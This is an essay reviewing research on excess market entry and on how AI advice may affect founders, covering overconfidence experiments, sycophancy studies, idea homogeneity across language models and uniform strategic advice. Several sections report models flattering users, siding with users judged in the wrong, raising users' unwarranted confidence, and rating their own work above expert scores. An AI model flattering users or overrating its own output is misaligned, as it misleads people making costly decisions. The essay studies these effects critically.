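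Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, explain this by separating two kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, and overplacement is thinking you did better relative to other people than you did. The two often move in opposite directions. In one of their experiments, people got 7.3 out of 10 on an easy quiz but guessed 6.1, and got 1.9 on a hard one but guessed 4.1. People who are unsure of their own score guess towards the middle. They are even less sure of other people's scores, so they guess those even closer to the middle. On an easy quiz, they therefore underestimate others more than themselves and think they did better than others. On a hard quiz, they overestimate others more than themselves and think they did worse.

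Cain and colleagues gave 160 people, in blocks of 40, an easy quiz and a hard quiz, and then made them choose which to compete on. One competition had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize, each awarded by a lottery that gave more tickets to people who ranked higher. If people cared only about the money, about two thirds should have chosen the larger prize, whichever quiz it was on. Instead, 70% chose the easy quiz when it had the larger prize, and 64% chose it when it had the smaller one. In the second case, about 26 people in each block competed for $45 and 14 competed for $90, so the average person could expect to win $1.76 on the easy quiz and $6.21 on the hard one.

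Everyone in this experiment had to enter a competition, so the level of entry was fixed. All of the crowding came from correlated choices, because people shared a sense of which competition was easy. In a second experiment, people could decline both competitions in exchange for a 10% chance of $15. Only 15% did, while 64% chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one. Of the 103 who chose the easy quiz, 81 could have expected to win more on the hard one.

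People chose the quiz on which they thought they ranked well, and these beliefs about rank predicted their choices better than their estimates of their absolute scores did. But average overplacement was small, at 0.3 of a question on the easy quiz in the first experiment, which seems too little to explain such a lopsided split. People may also have liked competing at something they could do.

Field data fit the same pattern, though more loosely. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, and compared the answers with firm start rates in 118 industries from 1985 to 1995. Industries that people felt they understood had more new firms relative to existing ones, even after adjusting for how high people thought the barriers to entry were. This doesn't show that those industries had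 too many firms, because a high start rate may just reflect high turnover.

Overplacement on easy tasks would overcrowd businesses such as cleaning and catering and leave room in trades that look difficult, whereas the general overconfidence in the original account would lead to too many founders in every market.

### Losing money without being overconfident

New firms could also fail in large numbers even if founders were unbiased. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia model potential founders who each have an imperfect estimate of their own skill. They enter if their estimate is high enough to make entry look worthwhile, and succeed if their true skill is above some threshold. The estimates are right on average, but some people who overrate themselves enter and fail, while some who underrate themselves stay out. We see the failures but not the businesses that the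 second group would have built.

In their simulations, fewer entrants fail when people's estimates of their skill are more accurate. In a market where only the top 16% would succeed, 84% of entrants fail if the estimates contain no information, but only 8% fail if the correlation between estimated and true skill is 0.9. Even when people underestimate their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, 22% of entrants to this market fail if the correlation is 0.5.

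Hogarth and Karelaia use the model to criticise the comparison between chance and skill rounds. A person may sensibly stay out of a market with few prizes when they know nothing about their rank, but enter it when they have some evidence that they are good. More entry in skill rounds therefore doesn't prove overconfidence.

This is a good objection to the results from the ordinary sessions, where combined profit was lower under skill but still positive, but it works less well for the self-selected sessions. People who judge their own chances correctly enter only if they expect at least to break even, so as a group they shouldn't lose money on average. The self-selected entrants together lost about $13 per round. The model also leaves out crowding, because a founder's success depends on a fixed threshold and not on how many others enter, so it can explain why many new firms fail but not why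 a market has too many of them.

People may also enter because they like betting on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, gave people in Barcelona a test of general knowledge and logic and then offered them pairs of gambles. One gamble had a 50% chance of winning. The chance of winning the other was the person's percentile on the test, which they didn't know. They chose the unknown odds 47% of the time. A control group, for whom the unknown odds had nothing to do with the test, did so 33% of the time.

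Overconfidence didn't seem to affect whether people gambled on their own rank. People who took a hard version of the test overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions out of 20, and people who took an easy version underestimated theirs by 1.8, but the two groups took the gamble about equally often. The experiment had only 52 people across both groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also had no market that could become crowded.

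If people enjoy betting on their own competence, that could explain much of what Camerer and Lovallo found, including the large effect in the self-selected sessions, since trivia fans would enjoy a trivia contest most. It would also make the losses less of a problem. A keen baker who opens a bakery expecting to earn less than in an office job is giving up income for something they want. Existing bakeries still lose customers, though, so entry can still be excessive for society as a whole.

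People can also enter too often when skill plays no part. In the experiment by Laferrière and colleagues, the same groups played a version in which one randomly chosen entrant took all the money. For any given number of entrants, the expected payoff was the same as in the other version but the risk was much greater. Cautious people should therefore have entered less, but the average number of entrants rose from 4.4 to 6.1. With six entrants, each could expect about 33 points, compared with 45 for staying out.

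Laferrière and colleagues tested whether players misjudged how many others would enter, believed they could influence the draw, or enjoyed beating others, and found no support for any of them. The best explanation was that people give too much weight to small chances of large prizes. This seems most relevant to apps, music and online shops, where a few top-ranked sellers may take most of the sales.

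### What this predicts for advice

Nobody appears to have published a market entry experiment that randomly gives some human players AI advice and others none. Any conclusions about AI advice drawn from entry experiments without AI are therefore inferences.

These experiments suggest that an advisor who judges each idea by itself will neglect rivals, as the participants did. Suppose 14 trivia fans each ask a model whether to enter a trivia contest with four prizes. The model tests them and correctly tells each one that they know a lot about sports. But the payoff depends on rank, and the other 13 have heard the same thing. This neglect would occur even if the model never flattered anyone, and sycophancy would add to it.

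The closest evidence is another part of the experiment by Grieco and Hogarth. After the first set of gambles, they told people how many questions they had answered correctly, but not how they ranked, and offered the same gambles again. People who had taken the easy test mostly learned that they had done better than they thought. They bet on their rank in 2.6 of the six choices before the feedback and 3.8 after it. People who had taken the hard test went from 3.2 to 1.7. The scores carried some information, and choices fitted people's real odds better afterwards. But a whole group can't move up or down in its own ranking, so the average shift in each group was a mistake, and accurate feedback about absolute performance was enough to cause it.

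Practical help could have a similar effect. If a model makes it easy to build a website and write a business plan, founders will notice how much better their own businesses look and may forget that their rivals' have improved just as much. Cain and colleagues' account of easy tasks implies that overplacement should then grow in the markets where AI helps most.

An advisor could try to correct the neglect by saying how many rivals to expect, but the evidence that this would work is mixed. When Cain and colleagues asked people to explain their choice of quiz, those who mentioned how much competition they expected had picked the better-paying market 72% of the time, compared with 44% for everyone else. The people who mentioned competition may just have been more careful thinkers. In the second experiment, half of the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing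 a quiz themselves. This made no difference, as 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the rest. Camerer and Lovallo also found extra entry among people who already had a good idea of how many others would enter.

However, participants in these experiments could rely only on their own guesses. An advisor could tell them more, and should probably describe how good the rivals are as well as how many there are. In a contest with four prizes and 12 likely entrants, it could say that the average entrant will lose $2.50, and that a player must finish in the top third to win anything, against rivals who also entered because they thought they were good. In the model by Hogarth and Karelaia, better information about one's own chances reduces both failures and missed opportunities. A general warning that made everyone less confident would reduce failures but would also keep out more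 people who would have succeeded.

Such information would probably help people less if they enter because they enjoy the work, since they may already accept lower earnings. Knowing the number of rivals may also not be enough in a market where one seller takes nearly everything. Players in the winner-take-all game knew that only one entrant would win, and they still entered too often. Telling people what a typical entrant earns, which was nothing in that game, might work better.

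## Whether AI advice makes people bolder

Even without encouragement, people in entry experiments crowd into contests they think they are good at. An AI advisor could worsen this by flattering them or reduce it by pointing out something they had overlooked. In the largest experiment on the question, AI models did both in the same conversations. Which effect is stronger matters for how many people enter a market and how closely their decisions move together.

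### How training produces flattery

Preference tuning can turn a mild taste for agreement among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose two answers to someone planning a candle shop are equally accurate, but one opens with praise and the other with a doubt, and raters pick the praise 60% of the time. The developer typically trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, and if the first answer leads by d, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is

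1/(1 + e^(−d))

A 60% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.41.

The developer then adjusts the advisor to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier answers. If the penalty has weight k, the optimal adjustment multiplies the advisor's odds of opening with praise by e^(d/k). With k = 0.1, that factor is about 57, so an advisor that opened with praise half the time would now do so 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the doubt.

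Ratings from ordinary users can push the same way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed with them. They think training models to satisfy users has probably already made the models more sycophantic. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users noticed that it agreed with almost anything. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, gives a risky business idea as an example of what the model would endorse.

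Later training can also make a model less optimistic. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones when they estimate probabilities. Alignment training, which includes preference tuning, reduced this bias in all five pairs of Qwen models it compared and increased it in all four pairs of Llama models. Optimism about events differs from flattery, but the result suggests that the effect of tuning depends heavily on how each developer does it.

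### Flattery about personal conduct

Cheng and colleagues compared how often 11 models and humans endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Averaged over their tests, the models did so 49% more often, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

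The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

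Neither a cold, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect. Participants also rated the sycophantic and critical models as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

These experiments all concerned personal conduct, not decisions about whether to enter a market. But the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and this may carry over to business advice. If flattering business advice similarly focuses on the founder and includes little about rivals, it would reinforce the neglect of competitors that people already show in entry games.

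The experiments also lacked a group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The 25% is therefore the difference between an advisor that endorses and one that objects. It doesn't measure whether people end up surer of themselves than if they had never asked for advice.

### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

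In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included splitting money between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings and contributing to a shared fund. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, without AI advice, or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

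The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when it favoured that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected such advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Without a chat, the two groups' decisions differed by about one standard deviation. The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Participants also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer, so they seem to have learned something from the chat despite its slant.

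Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users know that the advisor flatters. The advisor shifts its own estimate towards what the user wants to hear. The user subtracts the flattery they expect and averages the result with their own prior estimate. Suppose an optimist thinks a car detailing business would earn $60,000 a year, a pessimist thinks $20,000, and the advisor's honest estimate is $30,000. Each user gives the advice half the weight.

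| Case (thousands of dollars) | Optimist hears | Pessimist hears | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 60 and 20 | 40 |
| Flattery of 10, users expect 10 | 40 | 20 | 45 and 25 | 20 |
| Flattery of 25, users expect 10 | 55 | 5 | 52.5 and 17.5 | 35 |
| Flattery of 10, users expect none | 40 | 20 | 50 and 20 | 30 |

When users expect the right amount of flattery, they recover the honest $30,000 and flattery has no effect at all. It matters only at the margin, when there is more of it than they allow for. In general, if the initial gap is G and users give the advice weight w, the gap changes by

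w × [2 × (flattery − expected flattery) − G]

The advice pushes people apart only if the unexpected flattery exceeds half the initial gap. In this example, that flattery would have to be more than $30,000.

The experiment also tested a version of the chatbot instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning. This raised the share of supportive arguments from 62% to 77% and removed most of the convergence, but people still ended up no further apart than if they had not chatted. In the ordinary chats, people who used AI less than weekly converged less than regular users, as expected if they are worse at discounting flattery. These results fit the model, though they don't prove that users are consciously correcting for anything.

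Current products don't seem flattering enough to undo the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including ones released in 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024.

Users also found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful. This can fit with the preference for sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared endorsement with criticism, whereas both versions here took the user's side. People may like agreement up to about the level that products already supply and find more of it unhelpful.

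### More certain, if not more extreme

The most worrying result for founders is that the extra-sycophantic chat made people more confident that their initial leaning was right, by 0.12 standard deviations relative to people who had no chat. It didn't make their decisions more extreme. The ordinary chat had no such effect on confidence in the initial leaning, but it made people more confident in their final choice.

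Flattery from an AI could affect whether people enter a market even if it doesn't change their profit estimates. Two people may both expect a bakery to earn slightly more than their current job, but the less certain one may wait a year or start with a market stall. Flattery that removes the doubt could lead that person to sign a lease. An AI could also reduce doubt without praising the user. LaMontagne describes a distinction that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology draw between verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance, and numerical sycophancy, which moves a factual answer towards the user's belief. A founder who hopes to earn $60,000 and gets an estimate of $55,000 may treat the number as independent confirmation. The MIT team is testing both kinds in economic decisions and has not yet reported results.

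The results for risky and strategic decisions are inconclusive. Seven of the 30 tasks involved risk, such as valuing a lottery ticket or deciding how much to produce when demand is uncertain. Four were strategic, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game of guessing another player's guess. Advice narrowed the gap by 0.09 standard deviations in the risky tasks and 0.12 in the strategic ones, but neither result is distinguishable from zero or from the result for the other tasks.

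These numbers also don't show whether people took more risk overall, since the gap could have narrowed if everyone became bolder or if everyone became more cautious. None of the four strategic tasks was a market entry game.

The optimistic founder in the model's example starts at $60,000 and ends below that in every case with advice, because the advisor's honest estimate is only $30,000. Even heavy flattery leaves the founder more cautious than no advice would, though bolder than honest advice would. The founder would end up above $60,000 only if the flattery exceeded what they expect by more than $30,000, or if the advisor's own estimate were too high.

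The people who ask about a business idea are probably mostly optimists like this one, since few people seek advice about a business they don't want to start. That makes flattery more one-sided than in the experiment. There, leanings were split fairly evenly in most tasks, so the effects of flattery on the average largely cancelled out. If 80% of users lean towards entering and the advisor flatters users by $10,000 more than they expect, the average estimate ends up $3,000 higher than if it had flattered them only as much as they expected.

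### Fewer extremes, but more correlation

Flattery tailored to each user tends to preserve the differences between users. Founders might invest more money in their existing plans, but their decisions would be no more correlated than before.

Informative advice has the opposite effect. Suppose people's own estimates of what car detailing earns follow a bell curve with an average of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000, and anyone whose estimate exceeds $35,000 enters. If they form these estimates independently, about 31% enter. Now suppose they all ask an advisor whose estimate is equally likely to be $40,000 or $20,000, and give it half the weight. This halves the spread of their estimates, so fewer people are wildly optimistic, but it also moves the average to $35,000 or $25,000. About 50% enter in the first case and 2% in the second.

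| Advisor's estimate | Average estimate after advice | Share who enter |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | $30,000 | 31% |
| $40,000 | $35,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | 2% |

With advice, 26% enter on average, fewer than without it. But the correlation between any two people's decisions is about 0.3, three times the value that was enough to cause large swings in the market entry game. An estimate of $40,000 produces correlated encouragement, meaning advice that makes many people more willing to act at the same time and in the same direction.

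A weight of one half is probably too high for a short chat. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured implies a weight of about a fifth in their model. At that weight, the share who enter varies only between 19% and 35%, and the correlation drops to about 0.03. That would hardly matter among 20 potential founders, but among 2,000 considering the same online market, it would multiply the variance in the number of entrants by more than 60.

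The finding that sycophantic advice brings people's views closer together is reassuring about polarisation but less reassuring about crowding. It would normally be a success if AI users became less extreme, more accurate and closer to one another. Market entry is one of the few settings where thinking alike can be harmful, because it can lead people into the same markets.

After the ordinary chats in the experiment, people's guesses about what other participants had chosen also converged, by 0.11 standard deviations in the main specification. The chats apparently taught them something about other people as well as about the problem. A founder with a better idea of how many others will enter could stay out of a crowded market, but the chatbot was not meant to provide that information.

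### How models judge ideas

If users mostly see through flattery, it matters more whether the advisor's underlying estimate is too high. Users can guess that an advisor will lean towards their hopes, but it is harder for them to detect a bias in its honest opinion.

Of the 16 models in *OptimismBench*, 14 favoured good outcomes over bad ones. The exceptions were Anthropic's frontier models, Opus and Sonnet, which leaned towards pessimism. The benchmark doesn't test business ideas in particular, but if the results carry over to business forecasts, two founders with the same idea could get different odds depending on which company's product they use. That would make the advice slightly less correlated across founders, though customers of any one company would still share its bias.

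Investment advice is a closer match. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), whose *Biased echoes* reports that language models reinforce private investors' biases and increase the risk of their portfolios. However, a small investor who buys a popular share hardly affects its return, whereas a new bakery takes customers from the one next door.

Models also tend to grade leniently. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models graded assessments of the risk of processing payments for particular merchants. The models' scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payments industry experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each overrated their own work by more than a point, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated its own by only 0.2 points.

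A similar problem appears when models screen research proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters rejected 31% of the weak proposals, while one with 35 billion rejected only 19%. The larger model was much better at recognising good proposals, but apparently mainly because it approved more proposals overall. Giving a model access to the relevant literature helped only partly. One system with this access still approved about two thirds of the weak proposals at its strictest reported setting.

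These tests use expert opinion or labels derived from peer review as the standard, but experts can be wrong about business ideas too, and they often disagree. Because of this disagreement, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that an automated judge should reflect different experts' standards instead of assuming a single correct verdict. This matters for crowding as well as accuracy, because a model that reproduces the average expert gives every founder the same answer even when experts are evenly split.

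Actual results would be a better standard than expert scores. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) applies this standard in machine learning, where results arrive quickly. Five frontier models predicted how much each of a set of ideas would improve a system. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results. Models were better at predicting whether an idea would help than at identifying the ideas that would help a lot.

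The models were not especially optimistic about their own ideas, which is mildly good news for a founder who asks a model to assess an idea it suggested. But a new shop's success depends on rivals and customers the model can't observe, so I expect forecasts of business success to be worse than these results.

### What business owners did with the advice

The best field evidence on AI advice and business results comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including fast-food outlets, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly assigned some owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits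 in four surveys.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly above or below zero, depending on how the analysis treated extreme values. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial gained about 15%, while those below it lost about 8%. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that strong performers "may have benefited".

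Weak and strong performers asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something as a result. They differed in which suggestions they picked from the nearly two dozen that the average owner received. Weak performers were especially likely to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Strong performers found changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another introduced a car wash detergent that customers wanted.

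This analysis of what owners chose was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Still, it suggests that people can get varied suggestions from an assistant and end up doing much the same thing, because anybody can carry out the generic ones. Price cuts and advertising work partly by taking customers from rivals. If several neighbouring shops followed that advice, each would gain less than it expected. Otis and colleagues compared owners who had the assistant with owners who didn't, so their results don't show what would happen if every competitor used it.

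GPT-4 is also an old model, released in March 2023. Current models can research a local market, ask about the owner's situation and do much of the work a suggestion requires. They might help weak performers choose better, which would remove the main source of the losses. But the choices might not become more varied, because a model that picks the best suggestion for each user could pick the same one for many of them.

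Above all, the trial can't show whether the assistant would have persuaded anyone to start a business, because the participants already had one. The median owner had been running theirs for a year. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann didn't measure the decision to start a business either. A direct test would give a random half of the people who are considering a business access to an advisor, then record a year later who had started one, in which market, and how much it earned. It would also need to find out what the others did instead, because a count of new firms wouldn't show whether the advice had talked someone out of a bad idea.

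## How alike the ideas from language models are

If AI advice gives many people the same idea, it can crowd a market without making anyone bolder. Ideas from language models do seem more alike than ideas from people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Most of the evidence comes from stories, slogans and metaphors rather than business ideas, though Deng, Brucks and Toubia came close by repeatedly requesting ideas for fitness products.

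### Ways to measure similarity

The most common method compares ideas with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The average cosine over all pairs measures how similar the ideas in a whole pool are.

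This cosine score is easy to compute, but it mixes what a text proposes with how it is worded. Two plans for the same cleaning service may get a low score because one is formal and the other chatty. Plans for a dog-grooming van and a car-washing van may get a high score, although the two businesses would not compete for customers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* cites an earlier test in which a cosine of this kind was the best automatic measure of differences in content. It still did worse than human raters, and its performance dropped when the texts no longer differed in form.

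Researchers can instead sort ideas into concept buckets, so that every version of "clean people's houses" lands in the same one. The agreement rate is the chance that two random ideas share a bucket. This rate is closer to what matters for crowding, but it depends on how wide the buckets are. Two founders' ideas may share the bucket "a food business" but not the narrower bucket "vegan lunches for offices". Another language model often does the sorting, and it can make mistakes.

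A count of distinct ideas is simpler still, but it gives an idea that came up once the same weight as one that came up 500 times. Researchers therefore often report an effective number of ideas,

e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each idea's share of the pool. If n ideas are equally common, this equals n. For the model in the first section that put cleaning first 40% of the time, it is 3.6.

Two models can have the same effective number but crowd markets to different degrees. Suppose one model suggests cleaning 80% of the time and each of 20 other businesses 1% of the time, while another divides its suggestions evenly among three businesses. Both have an effective number of 3.0. But if 100 people follow the advice, the first model sends 80 of them into one market, while the second sends about 33 into each of three. The agreement rates, 0.64 and 0.33, show the difference. For measuring crowding, the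 agreement rate and the share of the most common idea are more useful than the number of ideas.

### Better ideas in a narrower pool

Much of the concern goes back to an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which Lu and colleagues summarise in their review. Participants wrote stories with or without AI help. Raters found the assisted stories more creative, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but the assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

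These results fit together if AI help replaces people's weakest ideas with the same few good ones. Suppose a hundred people each have their own idea, and a model offers them all the same idea, which is better than most of theirs. Those with worse ideas switch. The average idea improves, the people who had the worst ideas gain most, and the ideas become less varied.

An experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), also in the review, compared AI with a deck of creative prompts called Oblique Strategies. People using AI each produced more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. Everyone in the other group used the same deck, so a shared source of inspiration doesn't have to make ideas as similar as AI does. A card that suggests a way of thinking probably leaves more to the individual than a model that supplies a finished idea.

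The individual benefit extends to business ideas. In an experiment by Boussioux and colleagues (2024), outside raters gave higher overall scores to business ideas that people had developed with AI than to ideas from people alone. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) looked for prompts that make AI ideas more varied. There are signs that launched products have become more alike since ChatGPT's release.

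### Repetition within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* measured the models' own answers, with no human writers involved. Its dataset contains 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and about 15% of the requests involve brainstorming. The similarity tests used 100 of these requests and more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 models, each of which answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

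When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. When prompted for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models each produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. Paraphrased requests also produced verbatim overlaps, so users who word their requests differently can still get the same text.

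The study also found a possible cause in training. The researchers gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models. The scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people found about equally good. If people like ten answers equally but a reward model consistently scores one slightly higher, training will push the advisor towards that one.

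A cosine of 0.8 looks very high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers found for random pairs of answers, because those pairs mostly answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Their median cosine was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what different ideas would produce.

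That doesn't explain all of the similarity. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, *Artificial Hivemind* found 61% of similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the 61% seems to describe average similarity per request, while the lower rates describe individual pairs.

Labelling the ideas shows more clearly how alike they are. For the critique, a language model recorded what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. *Artificial Hivemind* had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but weavers appeared in only 13.6%. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weavers in 3.3%. The critique is right that the metaphors don't form two clusters, but one dominant idea with many rare ones is worse for crowding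 than two clusters would be. Among answers in the new sample that used a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so two picked at random would match at least 72% of the time.

Answers about time were unusually repetitive. Across 12 topics, including love, travel and food, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. If business suggestions were equally concentrated, nearly half of the people who asked would get the same one, even if they used different models.

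Switching providers probably helps somewhat. For each request, the original researchers took the 50 most similar answers in the pool and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable, and could be as low as one if every model had its own distinct answers. The chance that two people in effect share an advisor should therefore lie between the 30% and 56% calculated from market shares in the first section.

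Answers from the same model were no more varied in newer models. The critique covered 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average cosine similarity between answers from the same model was still 0.805.

However, neither study shows that people's ideas would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps making the comparison may just reflect what people say. The critique's researchers tried to collect human metaphors online for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

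### Comparing models with people

Azad and Baten compared three models with unaided people on three creative tasks: writing short stories, thinking of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a car tyre, and writing slogans for a new smartphone. None of these tasks asked for business ideas.

For example, 95 people wrote 659 slogans, each meant to be at most six words long. Azad and Baten converted the cosine similarity c between two slogans to (1 + c)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, and averaged it over pairs of slogans. This average, called crowding, was 0.596 for the human slogans and 0.926 for 50 slogans they requested from GPT-5.4 one at a time.

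The excess-crowding coefficient Δ is the difference between the two, or zero if the model is less crowded than people are:

Δ = 0.926 − 0.596 = 0.330

They also calculate a diversity ratio, which compares how far each pool is from complete sameness:

diversity ratio = (1 − 0.926)/(1 − 0.596) = 0.18

At a ratio of 1 or more, the model adds no crowding beyond what people produce. By this measure, GPT-5.4's slogans were less than a fifth as diverse as people's.

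The last step is to substitute Δ into the cost formula from the section on entry theory, γ(1 − e^(−XΔ)), where γ is the value of being distinctive and X is the number of other users. If Δ is the chance that any one other user's output makes yours redundant, the chance that none of the X users' outputs does is (1 − Δ)^X, or roughly e^(−XΔ).

For GPT-5.4's slogans, the loss is 28% of γ with one other user, 81% with five and 96% with ten. The earlier example assumed a Δ of 0.01, which made an improvement of 0.3γ worthwhile with up to 35 other users. The measured values of Δ range from 0.13 to 0.33, which lowers that limit to one or two.

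The table gives the results for all three models, along with the diversity ratio when each answer came from a model assigned one of 32 personalities.

| Task | Model | Δ | Diversity ratio | Diversity ratio with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Object uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
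| Object uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Object uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Without personas, every model produced clearly less diverse ideas than people did on every task. GPT-5.4 was the most repetitive on slogans and Claude on object uses, so a model's score on one task is a poor guide to how similar its business suggestions would be.

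I think the cost figures are too high, because the formula treats Δ as a probability, but here Δ measures similarity. Fifty slogans can share a rhythm and vocabulary without any two being interchangeable. Azad and Baten also sorted the object uses into concept buckets, which makes crowding the chance that two answers name the same use. The diversity ratios then rose to 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. Since Δ equals (1 − diversity ratio) × (1 − human crowding), it can be at most 0.13, 0.29 and 0.06. So the embedding figures were too high as estimates of how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini repeated an idea, by more than a factor of two for Gemini. The figure for Claude may be about right.

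The formula also leaves out the overlap that people produce without AI. Suppose two unaided founders have the same idea 3% of the time, and two founders who use the same model do so 9% of the time. With ten rivals, the chance that at least one has your idea rises from 26% to 61%. With 100 rivals, that chance is already 95% without AI, so using the same model hardly affects whether anyone shares your idea. But it raises the expected number of rivals with your idea from three to nine, which could overcrowd a market with room for only five.

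### Fashionable strategies

The study closest to real business advice is by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, published in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options in strategic dilemmas. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study covered 15,000 simulations and scenarios. The researchers use "trendslop" to mean advice that follows business fashion more than the client's situation.

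University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven choices:

- differentiation or commodification (offering something distinctive or competing on low cost)
- augmentation or automation (using technology to help workers or to replace them)
- long term or short term
- exploration or exploitation (trying new things or making the most of existing strengths)
- collaboration or competition
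- centralisation or decentralisation
- radical or incremental change

On most of these choices, the models consistently favoured the same option. Almost all recommended differentiation, and they nearly always recommended augmentation over automation. They also leaned towards the long term, even where a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. They differed notably only on exploration versus exploitation, where ChatGPT tended towards exploration and others towards exploitation. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both options at once.

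The researchers varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the question. Detailed company descriptions reduced the biases only modestly, so founders who describe different circumstances may still get similar advice. Rogelberg quotes the researchers' warning that a model can "sound highly tailored to your situation" while steering users towards the same few trends.

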